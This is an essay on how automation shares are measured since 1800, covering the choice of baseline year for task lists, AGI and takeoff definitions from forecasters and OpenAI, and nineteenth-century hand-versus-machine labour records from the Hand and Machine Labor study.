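# Automation since 1800 and the choice of baseline year for automation milestones

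## What it means to say that a share of tasks is automated

Automation is the transfer of a task from human labour to machines. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often measure it as a share, asking when machines will be able to do 20%, 50% or 100% of the tasks that people do. Many expect a large enough share to speed up economic growth, perhaps drastically.

That expectation fits poorly with the history of farming. In 1800 most people worked on the land, ploughing, sowing, reaping and threshing with hand tools and animals. In rich countries machines now do most of that work and few people farm. The farm share of the US workforce fell from about 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, according to White House figures quoted in QOSHE's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026). Someone in 1800 who predicted that machines would take over most of the farm work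 of their day would have been right, at least about rich countries, but badly wrong if they had also predicted that output would then double every two or three years. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the technologically leading countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years.

Davidson wrote that study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and argued that advanced AI could plausibly cause explosive growth. The farming story is an objection to Davidson's own thesis, which the study addresses under the heading "Why think AI automation will be different to past automation?" Since 1900, machines have taken over a great deal of work in production and research, such as long calculations, yet growth rates have not risen. Davidson finds the objection partially convincing. How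 convincing it should be depends a good deal on what "automation" means and what the percentage is a percentage of.

### Tasks, mechanization and automation

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, such as threshing grain or checking an invoice. A job is a bundle of tasks. Whoever draws up a list of tasks has to choose how finely to divide the work. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) covers 18,797 standardised tasks from O\*NET, a US database that describes what people do in each occupation. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use much smaller "atomistic" tasks and argue that every O\*NET task contains a wide variety of them, some easy for a machine and some hard.

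An unusually good record of tasks exists for the age of steam. In the 1890s, agents of the US Department of Labor found pairs of producers who made the same article, one by hand and one with machines, and wrote down each task in order, with the workers, the tools and the time it took. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) digitised the results in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*. Making a medium-grade men's laced shoe took 72 tasks by hand and 173 in the factory. Steam drove the machines in 80 of the factory's tasks. In others, workers sorted leather by eye or cut out parts with scissors and knives, much as the shoemaker had. Some tasks, such as firing the steam engine, had no equivalent in the hand shop.

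Atack and colleagues rightly put "automation" in quotation marks in their title, since they measure mechanization, by which they mean the use of an inanimate source of power such as steam or water. More broadly, mechanization means using machines to do work that people once did by hand, often with a person still operating the machine. Atack and colleagues quote a 1912 description of a machine that trimmed surplus leather from shoes. The engine moved the blade, while the operator held the half-made shoe upside down and turned it rapidly against the revolving edge. This still took skill, because a clumsy movement could cut into the upper and spoil the shoe.

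Automation in the strict sense requires that no person takes part. A combine harvester with a driver in the cab fails that test, although it reaps and threshes in one pass and, as Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note, replaces dozens of workers. These two Stanford economists use the word more loosely. For them automation is the switch of a task from labour to capital, the economists' term for machines, buildings and equipment. A firm makes the switch when

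ψₖ / r ≥ ψₗ / w,

where ψₖ is the amount of the task that one unit of capital can do, r is the cost of renting that unit, ψₗ is the amount that one unit of labour can do, and w is the wage. Put plainly, the machine gets the task once it does at least as much per dollar as the worker.

In the model, an automated task uses no labour, but the examples fit that definition less neatly. The two economists' slides for a January 2026 talk, also called *Past Automation and Future AI*, present automation as a single progression from people with hoes to horses with ploughs, then to tractors, then to GPS guidance. For most of that progression, someone still walked behind the plough or sat on the tractor. Dividing the work into smaller tasks removes some of this mismatch. If "bring in the harvest" is one task, the combine has only mechanized it, but if cutting, threshing and steering are separate tasks,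 the combine has automated the first two and the driver still does the third.

Some technical change is neither mechanization nor automation. A lecture for the International Economic Association (2025) gives new products, new energy sources and better materials as examples of technologies that do not automate work. All of these have contributed to growth since 1800, so even a perfect record of growth would not isolate the effect of automation.

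How puzzling the history of growth is depends on whether "automated" is meant strictly or loosely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harvest once took 100 hours of labour by hand and now takes 2 hours with a machine and its driver. In the strict sense, this harvest is not automated, because it still needs the driver. By that standard, machines have taken over far less of the work of 1800 than people tend to assume, and most tasks have yet to be automated, so steady growth is no surprise. Output per worker has risen fifty-fold, but the need for a driver for each additional machine limits further growth. In the loose sense, machines have taken over the harvest and most of the other farm work of 1800, yet growth did not explode, which should trouble a forecaster.

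Forecasters, however, mostly have the strict sense in mind. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) proposes a milestone that requires AI systems to do the work "unaided". *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) counts a task as automated only when there is enough AI to replace every human who does it. So an argument from mechanized farming compares past automation in the loose sense with future automation in the strict sense. This weakens the objection but does not refute it. In the invented harvest, 98 of the 100 hours did disappear, and anyone who expects a huge effect from removing the last two needs to explain why removing the first 98 did so little.

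### A percentage needs a list, weights and a year

"Half of all tasks" is not yet a quantity. To turn it into one, someone has to write down the tasks, give each a weight, and say for each whether machines do it. The automated share at date t is then

share(t) = Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(t),

where the sum runs over every task i on the list, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and aᵢ(t) is 1 if machines do the task at date t and 0 if people do. The weights can treat all tasks as equal, or follow the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. The choice matters: in the Labor Department's data, tasks with no counterpart in hand production made up 33% of machine-production tasks by count, but only 16% by working time.

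The list and the weights both come from a particular year, the baseline year. The choice of year matters because the tasks people do change over time. The hand shoemaker in the Labor Department's records spent 54 minutes per pair carving a last, the wooden form around which the shoe takes shape. The factory skipped this task by buying standard lasts from an outside supplier. It also employed foremen, inspectors and packers for tasks that the hand shop had never needed. Scoring the factory against the shoemaker's list would therefore give a different percentage than scoring it against its own list, even though the machines were the same.

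A fixed baseline keeps the tasks and weights of one named year, while a moving baseline is updated each year to the tasks then being performed. With a fixed baseline of 1800, the automated share rises as long as machines keep taking over old work. It may hardly rise with a moving baseline, because new tasks keep being added and the old ones shrink in weight.

Some published milestones specify a baseline year. One version of Karnofsky's requires AI that can perform, at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that "currently (in 2016)" make up most full-time jobs worldwide or account for over half of world wages. Davidson asks how long it will take AI to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, and weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forum post about the same work, uses 2022.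 The two-year difference probably matters little, though it suggests that the work did not rely much on the exact year. Davidson also concedes that the set of tasks in the economy is not fixed, and that AI will help create new ones.

Other figures don't specify a baseline year. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a survey that asked what percentage of human tasks machines could feasibly take over. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% within five years and 60% within ten. A respondent who had pictured the human tasks of 1800 would surely have given a much higher first figure. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, remarked that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans starts from this remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent* and gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more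 time for strategy and for the client. Within a few years that lawyer's job would consist of what had been the 10%, and a forecaster could take it as a new baseline, with 0% automated.

These milestones also differ from the historical record in what they count as automated. For Davidson, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year. The *Global Automation Atlas* likewise rates what available technology can do, and separates tasks in which people would remain central from those that machines could mostly take over. Records of farms and factories show what machines did, after decades in which owners replaced equipment and workers moved. A capability milestone may therefore come years before any effect on output, so a short period of ordinary growth after it would prove little.

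### Transformative change and explosive growth

Forecasts of automation's effects tend to conflate two outcomes, one of which is transformative change. Karnofsky defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. One is to reach the milestone about jobs and wages. AI also qualifies if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of one. Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

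Readers have often taken "transformative" to mean something smaller than intended. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, tried to correct them by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did as a result of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The comparison shows how large a transformative change would be, but it hardly provides a test for one. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) fairly objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of.

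Explosive growth is easier to pin down. Davidson defines it as growth of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, by more than 30% a year. At 30% output doubles in about two years and eight months. At 3%, roughly the recent pace, it takes 23 years. (These rates are for total world output, while the steady 2% is for income per person in the leading countries, so the two do not compare directly.)

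The confusion comes partly from forecasters using "transformative" in different senses. Davidson notes that Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" in a draft report to mean AI that drives world output to grow by 20–30% a year, which is a growth explosion or very nearly one. Karnofsky's yardstick for "transformative" is the industrial revolution, when world output never grew at anything like 30% a year, so a transformative change in his sense need not involve a growth explosion. The mechanization of the work of 1800 was part of a change that remade how people lived without making growth explode. Steady growth since then is therefore some evidence against an explosion from further automation, but it is not evidence that the effects of further automation would be small.

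### What the evidence has to settle

Whether the history counts against the forecasts depends on three questions.

The decline of farm employment is some evidence that machines have taken over most of the work people did in 1800, but it is not proof. A country can also reduce its number of farmers by importing food, and people in 1800 cooked, washed, nursed, taught and minded children as well as farming. The amount of labour needed to produce a given quantity of grain or cloth is better evidence, but the conclusion will still depend on whether automation is meant in the loose sense or the strict one.

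Growth may have responded to automation once and then levelled off. The steady 2% describes the period since about 1870, when mechanization was already well under way. Over a longer span, growth did rise. In the long-run estimates that Davidson uses, which are shaky for the early centuries, the growth of world output first passed 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If growth did respond once, the puzzle is why another century of automation did not raise it again.

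Atack and colleagues leave open whether the past is a guide to automating today's tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, sees a case for treating AI as one more technology in a long series, and also a case that this time is different, because machines might come to do every task more cheaply than people. In reply to the farming objection, Davidson says there is no particular reason to expect explosive growth if AI merely keeps up the earlier pace of automation, but there may be if it comes close to automating everything, because slow human work would then hold back few tasks. Jones similarly expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the essential tasks whose slow improvement limits total output. On this view, automating the last few per cent of tasks matters far more than automating the first ninety. But even a claim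 that everything has been automated needs to specify a baseline year, because machines could do all the tasks of 1800 without doing most of what people now do for a living.

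## Which year's tasks do automation milestones count?

It is easiest to see how far the baseline year can move a percentage in an economy small enough to work out by hand.

### One history, three percentages

The numbers in this example are invented. In 1800, people spend 75% of their working hours on farming, 10% on textiles and 15% on services such as teaching, nursing and cooking. In 2020, the shares are 2%, 8% and 90%. Between those years, machines cut the labour needed per unit of output by 98% in farming, 95% in textiles and 20% in services. The automated share is the average of these three savings, weighted by hours. The term "share" is loose here, because it counts the hours machines save even in tasks that still need a person, such as driving a combine.

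| | Hours, 1800 | Hours, 2020 | Labour saved per unit | Points added, 1800 weights | Points added, 2020 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 75% | 2% | 98% | 73.5 | 2.0 |
| Textiles | 10% | 8% | 95% | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Services | 15% | 90% | 20% | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| **Automated share** | | | | **86%** | **about 28%** |

The machines and the history are the same in the last two columns. A third way to count is to restart in 2020 with only the work that people still do. Machines do none of that work by definition, so the automated share is zero.

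The 86% means that what took 100 hours to produce in 1800 now takes 14: an hour and a half of farming, half an hour of textile work and 12 hours of services. The 28% is harder to interpret because automation has changed the sectors' weights as well as the savings. Farming has a weight of only 2% in 2020 because machines took over nearly all of it. If they had taken over the rest too, farming would have had no hours left to count in the average. If the last farm workers had then spread evenly over the other sectors, the automated share would have fallen from 28% to 26%.

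Statisticians who measure the cost of living face much the same choice. A Laspeyres index prices the earlier year's shopping basket at both dates, and a Paasche index prices the later year's. If hours of labour stand in for prices, the 86% is exactly a Laspeyres result. The 28% takes its weights from the later year, as a Paasche index does, but it isn't quite a Paasche result. A true Paasche calculation would compare the hours needed to produce the output of 2020 with the methods of each year. With the methods of 1800, the farm goods would have taken 100 hours, the textiles 160 and the services 112.5. That makes 372.5 hours for what now takes 100, a saving of 73%. Naming 2020 as the baseline therefore doesn't settle the figure, since the same data give an average saving of 28% and a total saving of 73%. The average is lower because it gives little weight to the sectors where machines saved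 the most.

The Paasche figure also requires prices that often do not exist. For example, nobody in 1800 could have produced an X-ray image in any number of hours. Price statisticians handle new goods by chaining: they compare each year with the one before, using only goods that both years have, and multiply the changes together. The equivalent for automation is the automation rate, the share of people's remaining tasks that passes to machines in a year. It does not require a list of tasks that stays meaningful for two centuries. But the product of two hundred such rates does not describe any set of tasks that anyone ever performed.

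Suppose AI takes over half of the work that people do in 2020, measured in hours, and all of it is in services that nobody performed in 1800, such as writing software and reading X-rays. Suppose also that the displaced people eventually find other work.

| What the percentage counts | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved since 1800, on 1800 hours | 86% | 86% |
| Labour saved since 1800, on 2020 hours | 28% | 68% |
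| Work that people still did in 2020, from zero | 0% | 50% |
| Work that people do once they have changed jobs, from zero | 0% | 0% |

The 1800 count does not change despite the loss of half the jobs in the economy, because services unknown in 1800 have no weight in it. Even if AI also removed a tenth of the labour that the old services still need, the count would rise only from 86% to 87.2%.

The task list from an early baseline year isn't always easier to automate completely, either. Of the 14 hours left on the 1800 list, 12 are service work, much of which people do in person. Software alone could take the restarted 2020 count to 50%, but taking the 1800 count to 100% would require machines that can wash a patient and quiet a classroom.

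### Definitions with and without a year

The best-known milestone of this kind comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its charter, published in April 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to the software developer Simon Willison, the wording has stayed the same since at least March 2019. The definition gives no year for the work and no weights for different kinds of work, and it leaves open whether to count the work people did before or after they changed jobs in response to the machines.

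Judged against the hypothetical list of tasks from 1800, the machines of 2020 nearly meet OpenAI's definition. They outperform people at farm work and weaving, which made up most of the valuable work then, and fall short only because the definition requires systems to be "highly autonomous". OpenAI presumably didn't mean the work of 1800. The natural reading is the work of the present, but the present could be 2018 or the day someone applies the definition.

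Other definitions also don't specify which year's tasks they count. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term for AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including projects that take months. *What will remain for people to do?*, which considers the paid jobs that might survive AGI, sets the bar at machines that are more productive than people at all economically useful tasks. If the bar is all tasks, it doesn't matter how they are weighted, but someone still has to specify which tasks count. A few of the definitions that METR collects avoid the need for a task list by naming an economic result, such as $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10% a year.

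Davidson's 2023 study of takeoff speeds, or how quickly AI goes from partial to full automation, is far more exact. It weights cognitive tasks by their value in 2020 and counts those that AI could "readily" automate, meaning profitably and within a year. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, so a plumber's job includes some.

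Davidson starts measuring when AI could readily automate 20% of these tasks. Davidson calls this threshold fairly arbitrary, but explains that a single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, while by 50% AI might already be having a roughly transformative effect. The 2020 weights also make it possible to convert these percentages into dollars. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so automating 20% of that labour is worth about $10 trillion a year. By the same arithmetic, AI was below 1% in 2023, because it was not yet adding the half a trillion dollars or so a year that 1% would be worth.

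In Davidson's simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% is 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs take less than ten months, and another tenth take more than twelve and a half years. Davidson's best guess, after allowing for things the model omits, has a median of three years and a wider spread. An online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which also weights tasks by their share of output in 2020, gives 3.6 years.

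Davidson notes that the measure would be hard to observe in practice and leaves open what the AI may cost, and that the economy does not have a fixed set of tasks. The changing task list probably matters little over three years, since few people can have moved into newly created occupations in that time. It matters more over a longer span, and half of the simulated runs reach 100% only after about 2043, when the 2020 weights would be more than two decades old.

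Korinek and Suh get rid of the baseline year by assumption. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* they suppose that all human work consists of "unchanging atomistic tasks", which differ only in their complexity. Write Φ(i) for the share of these tasks with complexity i or less, and let machines be capable of everything below a threshold I. The automated share is then simply

Φ(I).

As technology improves, I rises, while the distribution Φ stays the same. A percentage therefore means the same thing in every year.

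Economists usually describe technology as creating new tasks. *Tasks at Work* (2026), for example, treats the introduction of new tasks for labour as a separate force alongside automation. Korinek and Suh acknowledge this view but argue that it is true only of job descriptions, not of the small steps that make up a job. Prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for an AI model, is a new job, but people were already deciding what they wanted, drafting requests, reading answers and judging whether to try again before such models existed.

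This is a reasonable way to build a model, but nobody has a census of atomistic tasks, so it is hard to say what Φ(I) is today or was in 1900. It also fits the history of farming rather awkwardly. Korinek and Suh mention walking over uneven ground as a task that is easy for people but very demanding for machines, yet a reaper crosses the field on wheels. The hypothetical farms lost 98% of their labour even though machines may never have been able to do the hardest things a farmhand did, so the automated share of atomistic tasks could be far below 86%.

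Davidson's forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* makes a similar point about cognitive work. Most people farmed in 1700, and machines may already do over 80% of the cognitive tasks people performed then. But the methods these machines use are far from able to do all of those tasks. AI might likewise automate 20% of the tasks of 2020 by methods that do not lead to automating the rest.

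### Surveys, forecasts and company statements since 2025

Early forecasting surveys left the baseline to the respondents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, reviewed the methods for predicting automation. According to the review, the 2018 survey that produced the medians of about 20% now and 60% in ten years defined neither "automatable" nor the percentages. The ten-year answers ranged from 10% to 100%. Much of that spread must be real disagreement, but some could easily come from respondents interpreting the question differently.

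Recent studies do better when they start from a published list. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) takes its tasks from version 29.2 of O\*NET, the US occupational database. Its pool held 11,536 tasks, each with several concrete examples. Beginning in September 2025, people with experience of the relevant job judged how well AI models handled them. The version number serves as a baseline year because anyone who repeats the exercise in 2035 can use the same list, even if it looks outdated by then.

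O\*NET is too coarse for some purposes. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI hopes to track the automated fraction over time.

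According to the proposal, new tasks may also appear and old ones may become pointless. Human researchers write memos to summarise their results, but AI systems might inform each other in other ways. If future AI does research very differently from how it is done today, a list of today's tasks could miss the progress entirely. The list of a hand shoemaker's tasks could similarly have missed progress at a factory that bought its lasts ready-made.

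Benchmarks fix a narrower list of tasks. The Manifold forecasting question *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* depends on the share of a benchmark's projects in which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a human's. Forecasters can answer it without predicting what people will be doing for a living by then. This makes the question more precise, but a benchmark is only a small sample of work. Hundreds of experts contributed to OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many US occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, models reached parity with those experts soon after GDPval's release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

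Other forecasts use a moving baseline, usually without calling it one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what percentage of US work hours a later study would find to be assisted by generative AI. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reports that the experts expected 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Each figure is a share of the hours worked in that year. This is a sensible way to measure how widely people use AI, but it would be a poor measure of automation, because hours that AI eliminates drop out of the total. In the invented economy, AI takes over 50 of every 100 hours. If people then used no AI in their new jobs or in the old ones that remained, the share of assisted hours would be zero.

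The baseline for Ajeya Cotra's AI research milestone moves in a different way. In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, Cotra considers research at whichever company leads at the time fully automated if firing its whole technical staff would slow its technical progress by less than 25%. This test needs no list of tasks, because the staff will be doing whatever work machines have left them. It is also much harder to meet than one based on hours of labour. In the invented 2020, firing all the farm workers would stop the harvest, although machines have removed 98% of the labour. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

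*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) sets a clear standard of comparison but doesn't fully define the tasks. It asked economists, AI company employees and others about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI has it as cheaply and reliably as humans "today", and one example requires AI to write books of the standard that won Pulitzer prizes in 2025. The scenario narrows "most tasks" by naming occupations such as paralegals and customer service agents, but it doesn't list or weight the tasks. This omission probably does little harm because the forecast covers only four years.

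The baseline tends to come up when people bet on automation milestones. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, two people negotiated a bet on whether AI would replace 50% of knowledge-work positions by 2030. One of them would accept the proposed odds only if the 50% also covered any new positions created by then. This condition decides the bet in the worked example, where AI does half of the original 100 hours. If people fill 50 new hours with other work, AI does 50 of 150 hours, or a third.

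Metaculus, another forecasting site, mostly avoids the problem in its *Labor Automation Tournament*. The 93 questions cover topics such as the change in the number of US software developers by 2030 and 2035, and unemployment among new graduates. Statistical offices can measure these without deciding what a task is.

Companies have been vaguer than forecasters. In January 2026, Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence with the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that at the model's launch that September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI and left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Fried mentions no share of work and no baseline year.

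OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had attached contractual consequences to AGI. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Eight years of change in the labour market can hardly explain all of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived, since the work people did in 2018 and 2026 overlaps heavily. The terms "outperform" and "highly autonomous" are also open to interpretation, whichever year's work is counted.

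### Should the count follow people into new jobs?

Over longer periods the choice of baseline year matters a great deal, and people who have noticed this disagree about what to do. Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, would drop the concept of AGI as useless, because its economic definition is "relative to a particular time and culture". Togelius argues that once machines outperform people at some kind of work, it loses much of its value and people mostly stop doing it. They then find other valuable work, often work nobody could have imagined beforehand. Someone from a thousand years ago would have been baffled to hear that few people would farm and many would be financial controllers or rheumatologists. Togelius therefore finds it preposterous to claim that a technology would beat people at the work they invent in response to it.

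Togelius adds a thought experiment about sending a modern language model back to the distant past with a computer and a big battery. It could not milk the cows or bring in the harvest, and the economy of the time could support only a few wise advisers. Likewise, in the worked example, an AI that takes over half the work of 2020 adds nothing to the 1800 count.

Togelius is right that OpenAI's definition is relative to a time. A price index is relative to its basket in the same way, and statisticians deal with this by printing the base year next to the number. His objection shows that the definition is incomplete, but not that it is useless.

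The claim about work that people invent in response to automation is less secure, because it extrapolates from machines that could each do only a few things, such as threshing or weaving, and left people free to do everything else. If Korinek and Suh are right that new jobs recombine old atomistic tasks, then a machine that could do every atomistic task could do each new job as soon as somebody invented it. The record since 1800 can't settle this, because no machine in that period had anything like that range. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies may still choose to reserve the jobs of priests and judges for humans, even when machines could do them.

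In *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025), an engineer who writes as ParrotRobot on the forum LessWrong proposes fixing OpenAI's definition by letting the baseline move. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture. Farm machines still don't outperform humans at most economically valuable work, ParrotRobot argues, because they don't produce half of today's economic value. ParrotRobot suggests that OpenAI's words naturally mean that AI could still do more than half of the valuable work after the economy has adjusted. AI would then earn more than half of national income, and labour far less than half.

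On the invented numbers, this standard gives the intended answer for farming. All of farming, including the remaining farmers' own work, accounts for 2% of hours in 2020, so the combine falls far short of counting as AGI. The standard is also very demanding. If AI took over 50 of every 100 hours of work, people found 50 hours of equally well-paid new work, and all prices stayed the same, AI would earn 50 out of 150, or a third, leaving aside the income of other machines. But prices would not stay the same. If the AI services became 95% cheaper and people bought twice as much of them, AI would earn 5 out of 105, which is less than 5%. AI could reach half only if people failed to find enough new work, or if spending on what AI produces grew to exceed everything people earn.

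A commenter called robo thinks this gets importance backwards. In robo's example, someone in 1800 calls the year 2025 to ask whether mechanized farm equipment will matter. The caller learns that it makes up a tiny share of the economy, as do top hats, and concludes that neither will matter much to humanity. The commenter argues that it would be more informative to measure the value of the work today, before the economy adjusts.

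The 1800 weights distinguish the automation of farming from that of hat-making. Farming contributes 73.5 of the 86 points, whereas completely automating hat-making could add at most a tenth of a point if hatters worked 0.1% of all hours. On this point robo is plainly right. Davidson chose fixed weights for a compatible reason: a task's share of income tends to shrink after machines take it over, but total output still rises by the value of the automation. However, robo's measure is weak for inventions that mostly do new things. The 1800 weights for computers would be close to zero, which is as misleading as the small number for tractors.

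Robo later added a harder case, in which AI that can do any remote job becomes almost free while human manual work stays valuable. AI would earn next to nothing, so it would fail ParrotRobot's income test for AGI despite doing nearly all the world's desk work. ParrotRobot accepts this, reasoning that people in such a world wouldn't say they had AGI, because they would spend most of the day on work that AI could not yet do.

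That may be so, but it's a claim about how people would use a word. In the simple economic model that ParrotRobot has in mind, the share of income and the share of tasks are equal. They stay equal only if spending on a task doesn't fall as the task gets cheaper. In the invented economy, farming fell from 75% of hours to 2%, so the two shares can differ greatly.

ParrotRobot's better argument is that a fixed baseline ignores speed. A world could qualify if people slowly wrote more and more software over 50 years, until it covered half of the tasks they had started with. That would be ordinary economic growth, and it wouldn't feel as though anything had arrived. Similarly, in the worked example, the count based on 1800's tasks passes 50% on its way to 86%, and no single year has to stand out. Davidson concedes in the forum post that if AI took many decades to automate 20% of the tasks of 2020,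 it might feel like "progress as normal".

A fixed baseline can also solve this problem. Davidson's main measure is the number of years automation takes to go from 20% to 100% of one fixed list of tasks, and slow growth cannot make that number small. A milestone such as "half of the work of 2025, by value, within ten years" would also exclude ParrotRobot's 50-year scenario, while keeping the weights that reflect how important farm machinery was.

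For most forecasts, the best baseline is the year of the forecast. A milestone with that baseline measures how much of people's current work will disappear and roughly what the savings are worth. ParrotRobot's adjusted share measures how much the economy still depends on human labour after people have moved to other work, so it is the better measure for anyone worried about workers' bargaining power.

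The adjusted weights also matter for growth. Under a rule called Domar aggregation, productivity gains in a sector raise overall productivity roughly in proportion to the sector's revenue. If we use hours as a proxy for revenue, a 10% gain in farm productivity would have raised overall productivity by about 7.5% in 1800. In 2020 the same gain raises it by 0.2%, while a 10% gain in services raises it by 9%. Further improvements in the tasks machines took over long ago will therefore add little to overall productivity.

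## Production records: the labour that machines removed from farming and manufacturing

The worked example used invented labour savings of 98% in farming and 95% in textiles. For some goods, we can calculate real savings from production records by comparing the hours people needed to make a fixed quantity before and after machines arrived. Growing the same amount of wheat in America took 97% fewer hours in the early 1960s than in about 1800.

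### The Hand and Machine Labor study

The most detailed of these records is *Hand and Machine Labor*, the 1899 government report that supplied the shoemaking figures above. Carroll Wright, the first US Commissioner of Labor, directed it after years of collecting such cases. In 1886 he reported that one worker with hand tools turned and fitted one musket stock in a ten-hour day, while three workers with specialised machines finished 125 to 150. Some economists blamed labour-saving inventions for the period's strikes and depression, and in 1894 Congress ordered Wright to investigate how machinery affected labour and production costs. The work was somewhat urgent because the men who knew the old methods were "fast passing away".

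The report covers 672 articles, of which 626 are manufactured goods. Wright's agents began in the factories, where they took figures from account books and payrolls and questioned managers and foremen. Then they looked for someone who made the same article by hand. For about a quarter of the articles, they found workshops still making them by hand. For the rest, they tracked down people who had once done the work, or old records, one from 1813. Atack, Margo and Rhode point out in *De-skilling* that the agents left out bicycles because nobody had ever made them by hand.

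The agents scaled the labour time of each operation to a standard quantity. At one factory, six men made a batch of 300 steel garden rakes in 16 operations, and the report gives the times for a dozen rakes. Cutting the iron with water-powered shears took 2 minutes and 24 seconds. Inspecting the rakes and overseeing the works took 24 minutes and used no tools.

The result filled almost 1,600 pages, and Wright could not calculate an average from it. He called such a summary "impossible", though it would have been "of the greatest possible value". The first one came more than a century later and required modern computers.

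### From the shoemaker's bench to the factory

The agents also matched each hand operation to its factory equivalent, so a shoe can be followed through both processes. The shoemaker chose the leather in one operation and could cut the uppers for a pair from one hide. The factory cut the parts from different hides, so sorting and matching them became eight operations. Factory production no longer included carving lasts, and trimming remained a separate operation but was now done with power. The shoemaker had used two kinds of awl in two operations to attach the sole, which a heavy sewing machine combined into one. The factory also had to match the finished pairs, stamp them with the maker's name and size, and box them for shipment.

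Atack and colleagues sorted all the operations in this way. The first two columns of figures below come from their 2019 paper. The last comes from a slightly smaller sample in Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*

| What happened to the operation | Share of hand operations | Share of factory operations | Factory time as a share of hand time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed a single operation | 67% | 46% | 19% |
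| One became several | 13% | 15% | 15% |
| Several became one | 11% | 4% | 7% |
| Several became several others | 4% | 2% | 11% |
| Disappeared | 4% | – | – |
| Appeared for the first time | – | 33% | – |

The operations that disappeared had taken only 3% of the time in hand production. Of the new operations, 15% were the work of engineers and firemen, who ran the steam engines, and about 20% were supervising, inspecting, packing and similar tasks. The largest labour savings came where factories merged several operations into one, and these merged operations were the most likely to use steam or water power.

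### How much time the factories saved, and why

The 2022 paper finally computes Wright's average. It compares 4,405 operations, or groups of operations, that appear in both kinds of production. The logarithm of factory time divided by hand time averages −1.761, and

e^(−1.761) ≈ 0.172.

The factory therefore needed about 17% of the labour time, a saving of 83%. *Mechanization Takes Command*, an earlier working paper (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2020), gives a rounder figure of 85%. The saving is 86% for whole products, including the operations that disappeared and the new ones. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about how typical the factories were. Wright wanted the most modern factories available, and the products were not a random sample.

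The 83% saving in labour per article took most of a century, so it did not require rapid annual growth in output per worker. Atack and colleagues calculate that labour productivity in manufacturing would have had to grow by about 1.8% a year throughout the nineteenth century to produce it. They estimate that it actually grew by 1.5% a year.

It is tempting to credit the steam engine with the whole saving. But only 55% of the matched operations used steam or water power at any point. To isolate its effect, the 2022 paper compares powered and unpowered operations within the same product. Power cut the time by a further 65%, on top of whatever the factory saved in its unpowered operations. In logarithms the effect is −1.037, so power's share of the average saving is

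(−1.037 × 0.552) / (−1.761) ≈ 0.325,

or about a third.

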